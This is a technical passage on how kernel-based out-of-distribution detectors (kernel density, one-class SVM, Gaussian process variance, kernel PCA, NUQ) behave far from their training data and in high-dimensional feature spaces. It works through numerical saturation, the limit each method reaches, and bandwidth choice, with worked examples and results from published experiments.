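Even a perfect log-domain score measures only distance, which does not reliably indicate danger. Schultz and colleagues found that prediction errors generally rose with dissimilarity, but they note that an individual prediction far from the data can be accurate by chance. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* distinguishes three quantities that people call uncertainty: how likely the model is to be wrong, how unfamiliar the input is, and how reproducible the detector's verdict is. The log-domain score measures unfamiliarity. A score of 1200.5 is about 30 times as high as a score of 40.5, but the input is only 5.4 times as far away, and neither ratio estimates harm.

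### Recovering distance in robotics

*Kernel-SDF*, the surface-mapping library from the previous section, uses this approach in practice. A robot's depth sensor supplies points on nearby surfaces, and the library assigns each of them the value 1. A regression with a Gaussian kernel then predicts a value f at any other location, which falls towards 0 away from the surfaces. With l as the bandwidth, inverting the kernel formula turns that value into a distance:

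distance = √(−2l² ln f)

The library corrects for its underflow shift by adding a constant inside the square root.

The recovered distances are almost the same as those from a plain nearest-neighbour search. On eight simulated indoor scenes, the average error was 1.63 cm with the kernel method and 1.62 cm with nearest neighbours. On a real recording of a large site, the errors were 23.0 cm and 22.8 cm. The kernel method was better at estimating the direction to the surface. In the indoor scenes, its direction error close to surfaces was 0.19 radians, compared with 0.27 for nearest neighbours. It also gives smooth distances and an estimate of their uncertainty.

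This is good evidence that the logarithm works, though the evidence comes from two or three dimensions, not from a network's feature space. It also suggests that a detector that needs only the distance to the nearest reference point could compute it directly, without the kernel.

### A distance-sweep test

An engineer can find out where a detector's score goes flat by starting from the feature vector of a familiar input and moving it in steps away from the data, such as directly away from the average of the reference points. At each step, the engineer records the distance to the nearest reference point and the score as the deployed system would store it, including any conversion to 16 bits or to 1 − k. The score has gone flat where further steps no longer change it by more than its usual noise. The test needs several starting points and directions because moving away from one group of reference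 points can bring the vector closer to another.

AUROC compares only two groups, so it can't summarise a whole sweep. Gneiting and Walz's coefficient of predictive ability (CPA) extends it to outcomes with many values, such as distance. CPA is a weighted average of the AUROCs at every possible cutoff between "near" and "far". A perfect ranking gets 1 and a constant score gets 0.5.

The table shows the test's results for the three-point example, with inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50 bandwidths from the nearest point.

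| Stored score | First distance in the flat region | CPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − sum, 32-bit | 6σ | 0.64 |
| 1 − sum, 64-bit | 9σ | 0.70 |
| Sum, 32-bit | 15σ | 0.81 |
| Sum, 64-bit | 39σ | 0.99 |
| Log-domain score | none up to 50σ | 1.00 |

CPA depends on how far the sweep goes. Extending it to 500σ would lower every value except the last, so the distance at which the score goes flat is more useful. The engineer can compare that distance with the distances of held-out familiar inputs. If nearly all of those inputs are within 3σ and the score goes flat at 6σ, saturation does not prevent detection, but the detector can rank unfamiliar inputs only between about 3σ and 6σ. If many familiar inputs are beyond 6σ, detection itself becomes unreliable.

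The sweep tests the score but not the network, because some of the feature vectors it uses may not correspond to any real input. A fuller test would alter the inputs, for example by blurring a photograph a little more at each step, and measure how far the feature vector moves. That distance may not grow with the blur.

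## What does each kernel method report far from its data?

The detectors so far used the similarities almost directly, by taking the largest or adding them up. Other kernel methods subtract a constant from the sum, divide by the sum, or multiply the similarities by a matrix. When every similarity goes to 0, whatever is left in the formula becomes the output for every far input. The method then flags all of these inputs if that value is on the unfamiliar side of the threshold, and accepts them all if it is on the familiar side.

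Most of these limits follow from the formulas in a line or two of algebra. The example with reference points at −1, 0 and 1 and a bandwidth of 1 gives numerical values for them. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, kₓ is the list of their n similarities to a new input x, and K is the n × n matrix of their similarities to one another.

### Limits on the warning side

A kernel density estimate is the kernel sum divided by a constant, n(2πσ²)^(d/2) for d features. Like the sum, it goes to 0 far from the data, so it flags every far input.

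The constant can still cause numerical problems. With 1,000 features and a bandwidth of 0.1, dividing by (2πσ²)^(d/2) means multiplying by about 10⁶⁰¹, which overflows to infinity in 64-bit arithmetic. Infinity times a sum that has underflowed to 0 gives NaN, and a detector that flags low densities would then miss the input. Dropping the constant or working with logarithms avoids this without changing the ranking.

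A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data without any examples of unfamiliar inputs. Cuturi (2009), in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning*, describes its aim as a function that is positive where the data lie and smaller where they are sparse. Its usual form is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

Training chooses nonnegative weights αᵢ that add up to 1, and the machine accepts an input if f(x) is at least 0. Far from the data, only the −ρ term of f(x) remains. With a Gaussian kernel, ρ is always positive because it equals the weighted sum of similarities at a training example on the boundary, and that sum includes the example's similarity to itself.

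If the boundary in the three-point example has to enclose all the training data, the weights are ½, 0 and ½, and ρ is 0.568. The score is 0.039 at the centre, 0 at −1 and 1, and almost exactly −0.568 from 5 outwards.

The margin is much smaller if the bandwidth is so small that the training examples have almost no similarity to one another. Each example then gets a weight of 1/n, and ρ is also about 1/n. With 50,000 examples, a far input scores about −0.00002, which is still a rejection but easily rounds to 0.

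Support vector data description encloses the data in a ball in an implicit space, where each input x becomes a vector φ(x) and the kernel is the inner product of two such vectors. For a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1 because k(x, x) = 1. An input far from the data has a similarity close to 0 with every training input, so its vector is almost perpendicular to all the training vectors. Moving the input farther away barely changes its vector's distance from the ball's center.

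With the ball's centre at a = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), the score is the squared distance to the centre:

‖φ(x) − a‖² = 1 − 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + ‖a‖²

Far from the data, the squared distance from the center approaches 1 + ‖a‖². The squared radius is the same expression evaluated at a training example on the boundary, where the middle term is still negative, so the limit is always outside the ball. In the example, the squared radius is 0.432 and the limit is 1.568. With a Gaussian kernel and matching settings, this method and the one-class support vector machine choose the same weights and rank inputs identically.

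Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) also works in this implicit space, where it finds the few directions in which the training vectors vary most. *Sparse Kernel PCA for Outlier Detection* (Das, Golatkar and Awate, 2018) describes Hoffmann's detector, which measures how much of a new input those directions fail to capture. The detector subtracts the mean training vector φ₀ from φ(x), takes the squared length of the result, and subtracts the squared length of its part along the chosen directions. The remainder is the reconstruction error, and the detector flags inputs whose error is above a threshold.

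For a far input, φ(x) is perpendicular to every chosen direction, because each direction is a combination of training vectors. Its entire squared length of 1 therefore counts toward the error. Subtracting φ₀ adds a constant, so the limit is between 1 and 1 + ‖φ₀‖². The error can never exceed the upper end of this range, so the limit is at or near the largest possible error. The average error on the training data is at most 1 − ‖φ₀‖², which is below the limit. If the detector keeps one direction in the three-point example, the largest training error is 0.158 and the limit is 1.633.

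Das and colleagues tested this score on handwritten digits, using 3,000 images of zeros as training data. It separated new zeros from other digits with an AUROC of 98.6%, and a version with far fewer nonzero coefficients reached 97.4%. However, they set σ² to the average squared distance between training images, so two images at a typical distance had a similarity of about 0.61. These results are good evidence for the method at a wide bandwidth, but they hardly test saturation.

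### Gaussian process variance

A Gaussian process is a model that starts with a probability distribution over functions and narrows it down using the training data. The kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Besides a prediction, the model gives a variance, which is a natural score for unfamiliarity. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give the formula, which for a Gaussian kernel with a prior variance of 1 is

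variance(x) = 1 − kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ

Here s² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. The formula does not use the labels themselves. The model starts with a variance of 1 everywhere and reduces it near training inputs, so the variance returns to 1 far from the data.

It returns quickly. The matrix (K + s²I)⁻¹ can multiply the squared length of a vector by at most 1/s², and each of the n similarities is at most exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance to the nearest training example. The reduction in variance is therefore at most

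(n/s²) · exp(−D²/σ²)

Far from its data, a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel returns to its prior variance. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and 10,000 training examples, the data can lower the variance by at most 0.11 at a point 4σ from the nearest example, and by at most 0.000014 at 5σ. In the three-point example, with reference points at −1, 0 and 1, σ = 1 and the same noise, the variance is 0.01 at the middle reference point, 0.53 at 2, 0.97 at 3 and 0.9999998 at 5.

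The exponent in this bound has σ² where the kernel has 2σ², because the formula multiplies similarities in pairs. The variance therefore flattens closer to the data than 1 − k does. With a single training example and little noise, it rounds to exactly 1 at 4.2σ in 32-bit arithmetic and 6.1σ in 64-bit, compared with 5.9σ and 8.7σ for 1 − k. As with 1 − k, far inputs usually still trigger the alarm after this rounding, but they can no longer be ranked.

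### Predictions that return to a default

The same Gaussian process also predicts a mean, kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, where y is the list of training labels. Far from the data, this mean goes to 0, or to whatever prior mean the engineer chose. A model that rates requests from 0 for harmless to 1 for dangerous, with the usual prior mean of 0, will therefore rate every sufficiently unusual request as harmless. Subtracting the average label before training only makes these ratings go to that average instead, which is also close to 0 if few training requests were dangerous. The variance would still be high for these requests, so a system that checks it could flag them.

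A support vector machine that separates two labelled classes has a similar default. Its score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is +1 for a safe training example and −1 for an unsafe one. Far from the data only the bias b is left, as in the open-set classifiers of Mendes Júnior and colleagues, so every far input gets the label that matches its sign.

For example, a machine with a bandwidth of 1 is trained on an unsafe example at 0 and safe ones at −2 and 2. If it fits all three exactly, its bias is 0.407, so it labels an input at 50 as safe. Swapping the training labels changes the bias to −0.407, and the machine then labels the same input as unsafe.

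The bias often depends on little more than how many examples each class has. If the bandwidth is very small, so that the training examples have almost no similarity to one another, a machine that fits them all has

b ≈ (number safe − number unsafe) / n

With 900 safe examples and 100 unsafe ones, b is about 0.8. The machine therefore labels every input far from its data "safe", the majority label, although it has learned nothing about that region. This is a particular risk for a safety classifier, because safe examples are usually easier to collect than unsafe ones.

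Cuturi writes the support vector machine without a bias term, so far from the data the score approaches 0, the boundary between the classes. The nearest examples still determine the score's sign until the similarities underflow to 0. After that, the label depends on how the software treats a score of exactly 0.

### Dividing one tiny number by another

Normalised kernel regression estimates the probability of a class as the share of the kernel sum that comes from training examples in that class:

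p(class c | x) = (sum of similarities to examples in class c) / (sum of all similarities)

Both sums go to 0 far from the data, but their ratio does not. The ratio depends only on the relative sizes of the similarities, and with a Gaussian kernel, a given difference in distance changes those relative sizes more as the input moves away. The table shows the share of the total weight given to the nearer of two neighbours when the other is always half a bandwidth farther away.

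| Distance to the nearer neighbour | Distance to the other | Weight of the nearer neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.5σ | 65.1% |
| 5σ | 5.5σ | 93.2% |
| 10σ | 10.5σ | 99.4% |
| 20σ | 20.5σ | 99.996% |

If the nearer neighbour is safe and the other unsafe, the method's confidence that an input is safe rises from 65% at 1σ to 99.4% at 10σ, even though the evidence is weaker at 10σ. A detector that treats high confidence as a sign of familiarity would accept the farther input.

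In 32-bit arithmetic, simple code fails once both neighbours are beyond 14.4σ, because both similarities round to 0 and 0/0 gives NaN. Subtracting the largest exponent first, as in the log-sum-exp method, removes the error but not the overconfidence. It may make the problem harder to notice, because the system now returns a normal-looking probability of nearly 100%.

Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification (NUQ) restores the missing information about density. In this method, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, start from normalised kernel regression on a network's features. For two classes, with η as the estimated probability of one of them, the total uncertainty is

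U(x) = min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) · τ(x), where τ²(x) = C · η(1 − η) / (n · p(x))

C is a constant that depends on the kernel, and p(x) estimates the density of training data at x. The first term measures ambiguity between the classes and goes to 0 when one neighbour dominates. The second term measures how unreliable η is due to a lack of nearby data. The method uses only the second term for OOD detection.

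For the neighbours at 10σ and 10.5σ, η(1 − η) is only about 0.006. But the density is more than 10²¹ times lower than at a lone training example, so dividing by it gives an enormous uncertainty and the method flags the input. In general, if the gap between the two distances stays fixed as both grow, the density falls faster than η(1 − η) and the uncertainty grows without limit.

To save time, NUQ sums over only the nearest neighbours. If those neighbours all have the same label, η is exactly 0 or 1, so the published formula gives τ = 0, however low the density. An implementation needs a small lower limit on η(1 − η) to prevent this. The mathematical justification is also weakest far from the data, because it assumes a large sample and a density above zero.

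In tests on a network trained on CIFAR-100, NUQ had an AUROC of 89.7% for detecting photographs of house numbers and 92.3% for detecting pictures of scenes. Using the network's own highest class probability gave 79.7% and 81.5%. DDU, which scores inputs only by their density in feature space, reached 89.6% and 92.1%, so density probably accounts for nearly all of NUQ's performance here. NUQ estimated that density with a mixture of Gaussians, as DDU does.

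With a kernel density estimate instead, NUQ had a clearer advantage on ImageNet. Its AUROC was 99.5% on one OOD set and 82.4% on the other, compared with 80.1% and 74.1% for DDU. One set contained artistic versions of familiar classes and the other new classes, but the paper's text and table differ on which had the higher result. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that a mixture of Gaussians fits ImageNet's more complicated features poorly.

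### A reconstruction error that falls to zero

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a different formula for the kernel PCA reconstruction error, and its limit is on the wrong side. Their Proposition 2 computes the error from the kernel matrix:

e(x) = ‖Aᵀkₓ‖

The columns of A are the eigenvectors of K with the smallest eigenvalues, which correspond to the directions that kernel PCA discards. A high error is supposed to mean that an input is OOD.

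The paper does not discuss what happens to this formula far from the data, and the derivation that follows is original here. The columns of A have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so multiplying by Aᵀ cannot make a vector longer. If D is again the distance to the nearest training example, then

0 ≤ ‖Aᵀkₓ‖ ≤ ‖kₓ‖ ≤ √n · exp(−D²/2σ²)

As the input moves away from the training data, the right-hand side goes to 0, and so does the reconstruction error. The detector treats an error of 0 as a perfect match to the training data, so it accepts every input that is far enough away.

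The problem comes from a step in the argument that works only for a finite number of features. In Proposition 1 of the same paper, the error is the length of the part of an input that lies in the discarded directions. The proof assumes that the kept and discarded directions together cover the whole space. But the implicit space of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, and n training vectors can span at most n of them. The eigenvectors of K therefore cannot describe the part of a new input outside the span of the training data, which for a far input is practically the whole vector.

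Leaving aside the subtraction of the mean, and assuming that K is invertible, the full squared error is

(1 − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ) + Σ (uⱼᵀkₓ)² / λⱼ

where the sum runs over the discarded eigenvectors uⱼ and their eigenvalues λⱼ. The part in brackets is the squared length outside the span, and it equals the Gaussian process variance without noise. It goes to 1 far from the data, while the sum goes to 0. Proposition 2 contains only the terms in the sum, and without the division by λⱼ. Restoring that division would change the scores near the data, but the limit would still be 0.

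The next table compares the two in the three-point example, with two directions kept and one discarded.

| Input | Error from Proposition 2 | Full error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training example) | 0.152 | 0.334 |
| 1 (training example) | 0.099 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.841 |
| 5 | 0.00016 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.000 |

Proposition 2 gives the input at 2 a higher error than the training examples, as it should. But the inputs at 5 and 10 have much lower errors than the training examples, so any upper threshold that accepts the training examples would also accept these far inputs.

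Fang and colleagues scale the features to length 1 before applying the formula, so two features can never be more than 2 apart. With a bandwidth of 1, every similarity is therefore at least 0.14. With a bandwidth of 0.1, however, two perpendicular features are 14 bandwidths apart, and their similarity is almost zero. The paper warns against very small bandwidths, because they make nearly all the training vectors perpendicular and leave PCA with no structure to find.

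The paper's main detector avoids this omission because it approximates the kernel with a finite list of features and computes the error directly from them. It also detected OOD images better than the kernel-matrix version did. The omission may be one reason, although the paper did not test this.

### Testing the Gaussian process limit

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested how six classifiers behave far from their training data. They generated two-dimensional data with two overlapping classes, so that they knew the true class probabilities, and trained each classifier on 250 to 10,000 points. Most of the data lay within about 30 units of the centre, and they tested the classifiers on points 80 to 120 units and 700 to 1,000 units from it.

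As its formula predicts, the Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty for OOD points on both main datasets, regardless of the amount of training data. With 10,000 training points on one dataset, its fitted bandwidth was 7.2, so the farthest test points were more than 80 bandwidths from the data. At that distance, similarities are exactly 0 even in 64-bit arithmetic, so the model returned its prior.

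By contrast, the neural networks with ReLU units mostly gave probabilities of about 1 and uncertainties close to 0, even when the researchers combined 20 networks or randomly switched off units at test time. Some settings produced higher uncertainty, but usually in networks that had learned the familiar data badly. Replacing ReLU with the bounded tanh function helped, but not consistently across datasets.

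The Gaussian process's own weakness is that its variance far from the data approaches the prior variance, which the software fits to the training data along with the bandwidth. In one dataset, the parameter that sets the prior variance fell from 1.97 with 250 points to 1.09 with 10,000, so the uncertainty of far points fell too. In an extra test with two statistically identical classes, the parameter fell almost to 0. A function that is flat everywhere best explains those labels, and the model had almost no uncertainty about this function even where it had no data. Its probability was still 0.5, but its variance no longer separated far inputs from familiar ones.

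The sixth classifier, a Dirichlet process mixture model, estimates the joint density of inputs and classes and derives class probabilities from it. Far from the data, this also means dividing very small numbers. The model's uncertainty there was high, but its probabilities drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew, although its prior should have kept them at 0.5. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect that the tiny densities caused numerical errors, but they have not confirmed this. They also warn against generalising from a few two-dimensional datasets. Still, if a network is this overconfident on such a simple problem, its uncertainty on harder data needs testing before anyone relies on it.

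### Why the kernel matters more than the Bayesian method

The workshop paper *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) challenged the idea that the Gaussian process succeeds because of Bayesian inference, the general approach of averaging over all the models that fit the data. D'Angelo and Henning developed the argument further the same year. Both papers use the fact that a very wide neural network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's design. This makes it possible to do the Bayesian calculation exactly and see what the kernel alone contributes.

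With a Gaussian kernel, the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density, which is what an OOD detector needs. This depends on the kernel having the same prior variance everywhere and a similarity that falls with distance. The kernel of a ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the squared length of the input, so an input near the origin can have low uncertainty simply because it is small. In two-dimensional tests, the uncertainty of such a network did not follow the shape of the data.

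The same problem occurs with images of handwritten digits. One familiar test image had much higher uncertainty than an image of clothing from a different dataset. The comparison used the most uncertain familiar image and the least uncertain clothing image, so it shows that ranking images by uncertainty can fail, but not how often.

A network can contain Gaussian functions and still have the wrong limit. D'Angelo and Henning analyse a very wide radial basis function network whose centres are drawn at random around the origin. Its prior variance at x is

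σ_b² + c · exp(−‖x‖²/σ_m²)

where σ_b² comes from the output bias, σ_m is a distance scale set by the spread of the centres and the width of the units, and c is a constant. Far from the origin, hardly any unit responds, and only the bias is left. Since all inputs share this bias, the training data can determine it quite accurately. Uncertainty therefore rises just outside the data and then fades again farther out. The Gaussian process with an ordinary Gaussian kernel avoids this because its prior variance does not depend on location.

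High uncertainty far from the data can also conflict with good predictions. D'Angelo and Henning compared a Gaussian kernel with a periodic one on data with a known repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had about half the error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty did not rise outside the training range, because it treats inputs one period apart as identical. This is reasonable if the pattern continues there, but otherwise the model will make wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

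These results are mostly for one- or two-dimensional problems, and D'Angelo and Henning caution that the link between variance and density probably gets much weaker as the number of dimensions increases. The limit, however, does not depend on dimension, because the formula always gives the same constant once all the similarities in it are 0.

### The limits side by side

The limits below assume a Gaussian kernel with k(x, x) = 1.

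| Method | Score | Limit when all similarities go to 0 | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Σ k(xᵢ, x), times a constant | 0 | Unfamiliar |
| One-class support vector machine | Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ | −ρ | Unfamiliar |
| Support vector data description | 1 − 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + ‖a‖² | 1 + ‖a‖², above the squared radius | Unfamiliar |
| Hoffmann's kernel PCA error | Squared length of φ(x) − φ₀ outside the kept directions | A constant between 1 and 1 + ‖φ₀‖² | Unfamiliar |
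| Gaussian process variance | 1 − kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ | 1, the prior variance | Unfamiliar, unless fitting shrinks the prior variance to almost 0 |
| Gaussian process mean | kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y | The prior mean, usually 0 | Depends on what the prior mean stands for |
| Two-class support vector machine | Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b | b | One label for every far input |
| Normalised kernel regression | Share of the kernel sum from each class | Nearly 100% for the nearest example's class | Familiar |
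| NUQ, density term | 2√(2/π) · τ(x) | Grows without limit if the neighbours' labels differ, 0 if they all agree | Unfamiliar if they differ, familiar if they agree |
| Proposition 2 of Fang and colleagues | ‖Aᵀkₓ‖ | 0 | Familiar |

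## Why can familiar inputs also score near zero?

The limits in the table apply to inputs far from the training data, but they also apply to familiar inputs if the bandwidth is much smaller than the usual distance between familiar inputs. A new familiar input then has almost no similarity to any stored example, and the detector gives it the same score as an OOD input. This does more harm than saturation at large distances because the detector can no longer separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A bandwidth that is too small is also easy to choose by accident, because distances grow with the number of features.

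### Distances between inputs with 2,048 features

ResNet50, a common image classifier, represents each image by 2,048 features just before its final layer. Suppose, for simplicity, that these features are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. For any one feature, the difference between two inputs has a variance of 2. The squared distance between two familiar inputs therefore averages 2 × 2,048 = 4,096, so they lie about 64 apart.

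The distance also varies little from pair to pair, because the random differences in 2,048 features mostly average out. This effect is called distance concentration. The squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8 × 2,048) = 128, only 3% of its average, so nearly all pairs are between 61 and 67 apart. Even the nearest of 50,000 training examples would be about 60 away from a new familiar input.

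| Bandwidth σ | Similarity of a typical familiar pair | Range for the middle 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e⁻²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ | 0 in 64-bit arithmetic |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.0060 | 0.0044 to 0.0082 |
| 45.3 (σ² = 2,048) | 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

With a bandwidth of 1, every held-out familiar input and every OOD input has a kernel sum of exactly 0. An engineer who tests the detector only on its training examples will miss this problem, because each example has a similarity of 1 to itself and so a kernel sum of 1.

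A wider bandwidth removes the zeros but leaves little contrast between pairs. At σ² = 2,048, almost every pair has a similarity of about 0.37, and no other bandwidth gives noticeably more contrast. To see why, let u be the typical squared distance divided by 2σ². A small relative change in squared distance changes the similarity in proportion to u · e⁻ᵘ. This factor is largest at u = 1, where the typical similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

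Detection can still work when contrast is low. Suppose an OOD source shifts the mean of every feature by 0.5. At σ² = 2,048, the average similarity to the training data is about 0.325 for OOD inputs and 0.368 for familiar ones. Each group's scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.006, so the two groups hardly overlap. But the gap between the averages is only 0.043, so a rough approximation of the kernel could hide it.

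Real features are correlated, so distances vary more. If the same total variance were spread evenly over only 20 directions, the standard deviation of the squared distance would be 32% of its average instead of 3%. The average would still be 4,096, so a bandwidth of 1 would still be far too small.

### The median heuristic and software defaults

The usual rule of thumb for the bandwidth is the median heuristic, and *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) explains the reasoning behind it. As the bandwidth goes to 0, the matrix of similarities between training examples becomes the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. As it goes to infinity, every entry becomes 1. Both extremes lose all information about the data, so the heuristic picks a bandwidth in the middle range of the distances between training examples.

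Let H be the median squared distance between pairs of training examples. Some researchers set the squared bandwidth σ² to H and others to H/2. With the kernel exp(−d²/2σ²), a pair at the median distance has a similarity of 0.61 or 0.37, respectively. Garreau and colleagues use H/2 but leave out the 2 in the kernel's exponent, which gives 0.14. All three versions keep typical familiar pairs well above zero, but two papers that report using "the median heuristic" may have used different kernels.

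The heuristic gives a larger bandwidth when there are more features. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing* (2015) shows that H is about twice the summed variance of the features, which is 4,096 in the example above. In simulations with Gaussian data, *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) found average bandwidths of about 10 with 100 features and 14 with 200. These are close to √100 and √200, the values the H/2 version gives for features with a variance of 1.

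Other kernel methods can also fail when the bandwidth doesn't grow in this way. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) discusses tests of whether two batches of data come from the same source. It cites experiments in which these tests were poor at detecting a difference when the bandwidth stayed constant or grew more slowly than the square root of the number of features.

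The median heuristic can make the bandwidth too large when the training data contain many classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, 99.9% of pairs compare different classes, so the median mostly measures the gaps between classes. Suppose two classes are tight clusters 10 units apart, so H is about 100. With σ² = 50, a familiar input 1 unit from its own class has a similarity of 0.99 to that class and about 0.37 to the other, or 1.36 in total. An OOD input halfway between the classes has a similarity of 0.78 to each, or 1.56 in total, so a kernel sum ranks it as more familiar. Basing the bandwidth on the median distance from held-out familiar inputs to their nearest training example would make it smaller and avoid this error.

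According to Garreau and colleagues, the R package kernlab uses the median by default for its support vector machines. The scikit-learn default described earlier is instead γ = 1 divided by the number of features, which adjusts for the number of features but not their scale. In the example with 2,048 features, it gives a typical similarity of e⁻², or about 0.14. If every feature had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the typical similarity would be e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Rescaling each feature to a variance of 1 before computing the kernel prevents this.

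A small fixed bandwidth can work if the network is trained with the kernel, as in DUQ, because training can move familiar inputs close to their class centres. A detector added to an already trained network needs a bandwidth that suits the network's existing features.

### A Gaussian kernel that performed at chance

Fang and colleagues report an experiment in which a Gaussian kernel failed completely. They fitted kernel PCA to the 2,048 features of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and used the reconstruction error as the detection score. They tested it on four OOD sets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures.

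The comparison covers several kernels, each with and without length normalisation, which divides every feature vector by its own length. The cosine kernel is the inner product of two length-normalised vectors. The Laplacian kernel resembles the Gaussian but uses exp(−γ × the sum of absolute differences). The table gives AUROC for each OOD set, followed by the averages.

| Kernel | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
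|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 52.0% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 87.8% | 57.46% | 84.41% |
| Polynomial | 53.1% | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.0% | 47.22% | 96.91% |
| Laplacian | 50.3% | 50.3% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 50.17% | 94.82% |
| Gaussian | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.8% | 50.60% | 94.88% |
| Cosine | 83.4% | 79.9% | 73.8% | 98.3% | 83.86% | 58.40% |
| Polynomial, normalised lengths | 84.5% | 75.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 77.95% | 68.01% |
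| Laplacian, normalised lengths | 78.0% | 76.7% | 70.2% | 97.6% | 80.60% | 62.54% |
| Gaussian, normalised lengths | 89.3% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 98.1% | 87.53% | 48.60% |

The plain Gaussian kernel did about as well as random guessing on every OOD set. Ordinary PCA reached 87.8% on Textures with the same features, so the features contained useful information that the plain Gaussian kernel lost. Normalising the features' lengths gave the Gaussian kernel the best average in the table. Fang and colleagues derived the normalised version from a nearest-neighbour detector that also normalises lengths. It also worked on a smaller network, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 94.95%.

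### What length normalisation changes

After normalisation, the squared distance between two vectors depends only on the angle θ between them:

squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ

Normalised vectors are therefore never more than 2 apart, whatever the number of features, and a bandwidth near 1 is reasonable.

Normalising vectors to unit length doesn't remove distance concentration. In a high-dimensional space, independent random unit vectors are almost perpendicular, so the distances between them are all close to √2.

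Normalisation also discards the length of the features. If an unusual input produces features in a familiar direction but ten times as long, normalisation makes them indistinguishable from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues found that feature length differed clearly between familiar and OOD images, so discarding it loses some useful information. In their experiment, the benefit of normalising was much larger than this loss.

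### Unequal lengths or saturation?

Fang and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain kernels to those unequal lengths. In a 2025 follow-up, they explain that PCA subtracts the average training vector from every input. If OOD vectors differ in length from training vectors, their average also differs, so subtracting the training average puts them in a misleading position.

Unequal vector lengths explain the results of ordinary PCA well, but they explain those of the Gaussian kernel less well. Kernel PCA subtracts the average in the implicit space, where a Gaussian kernel gives every vector a length of 1. Unequal lengths in the original space can still distort the distances that go into the kernel. For example, OOD vectors that are shorter than familiar ones may lie closer to the training data. But this distortion should help on some OOD sets and hurt on others, as it may have done for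 ordinary PCA and the polynomial kernel, whose AUROCs range from 43% to 88%. The Gaussian and Laplacian AUROCs are all between 49.8% and 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from an uninformative score.

Saturation explains this pattern better. If γ is too large, the mapped training vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and, as Fang and colleagues warn, PCA has no structure to find. New familiar images and OOD images are also both almost perpendicular to all the training vectors, so they have practically the same reconstruction error.

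They give this warning about the length-normalised kernel, the only one for which they vary γ, but the plain kernel is more prone to the problem. Suppose γ gives two normalised vectors a similarity of 0.37. Scaling both vectors to a length of 10 would multiply their squared distance by 100 and reduce their similarity to e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The plain Laplacian kernel has the same problem. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1, the absolute differences between two vectors add up to about 2,311, so γ = 1 gives a similarity of about e⁻²³¹¹.

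### The noise in random Fourier features

The experiment also used an approximation that can hide small similarities. Exact kernel PCA on ImageNet would need a matrix of 1.28 million by 1.28 million similarities. Fang and colleagues avoided this for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels with random Fourier features, which replace the kernel with a finite list of M random cosine waves:

φ(x) = √(2/M) · [cos(ω₁ · x + u₁), …, cos(ω_M · x + u_M)]

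For a Gaussian kernel, each entry of the frequency vectors ωᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/σ², and each phase uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 2π. The inner product of φ(x) and φ(r) is an average of M random terms, and its expected value is k(x, r).

Any single set of waves gives an error around that value. A trigonometric identity splits each term into two parts:

2 cos(ω · x + u) cos(ω · r + u) = cos(ω · (x − r)) + cos(ω · (x + r) + 2u)

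When x and r are far apart, both parts behave like the cosine of a random angle, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of ½. The whole term has a variance of 1, so the average of M terms has a standard deviation of 1/√M. With the 4,096 features in this experiment, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

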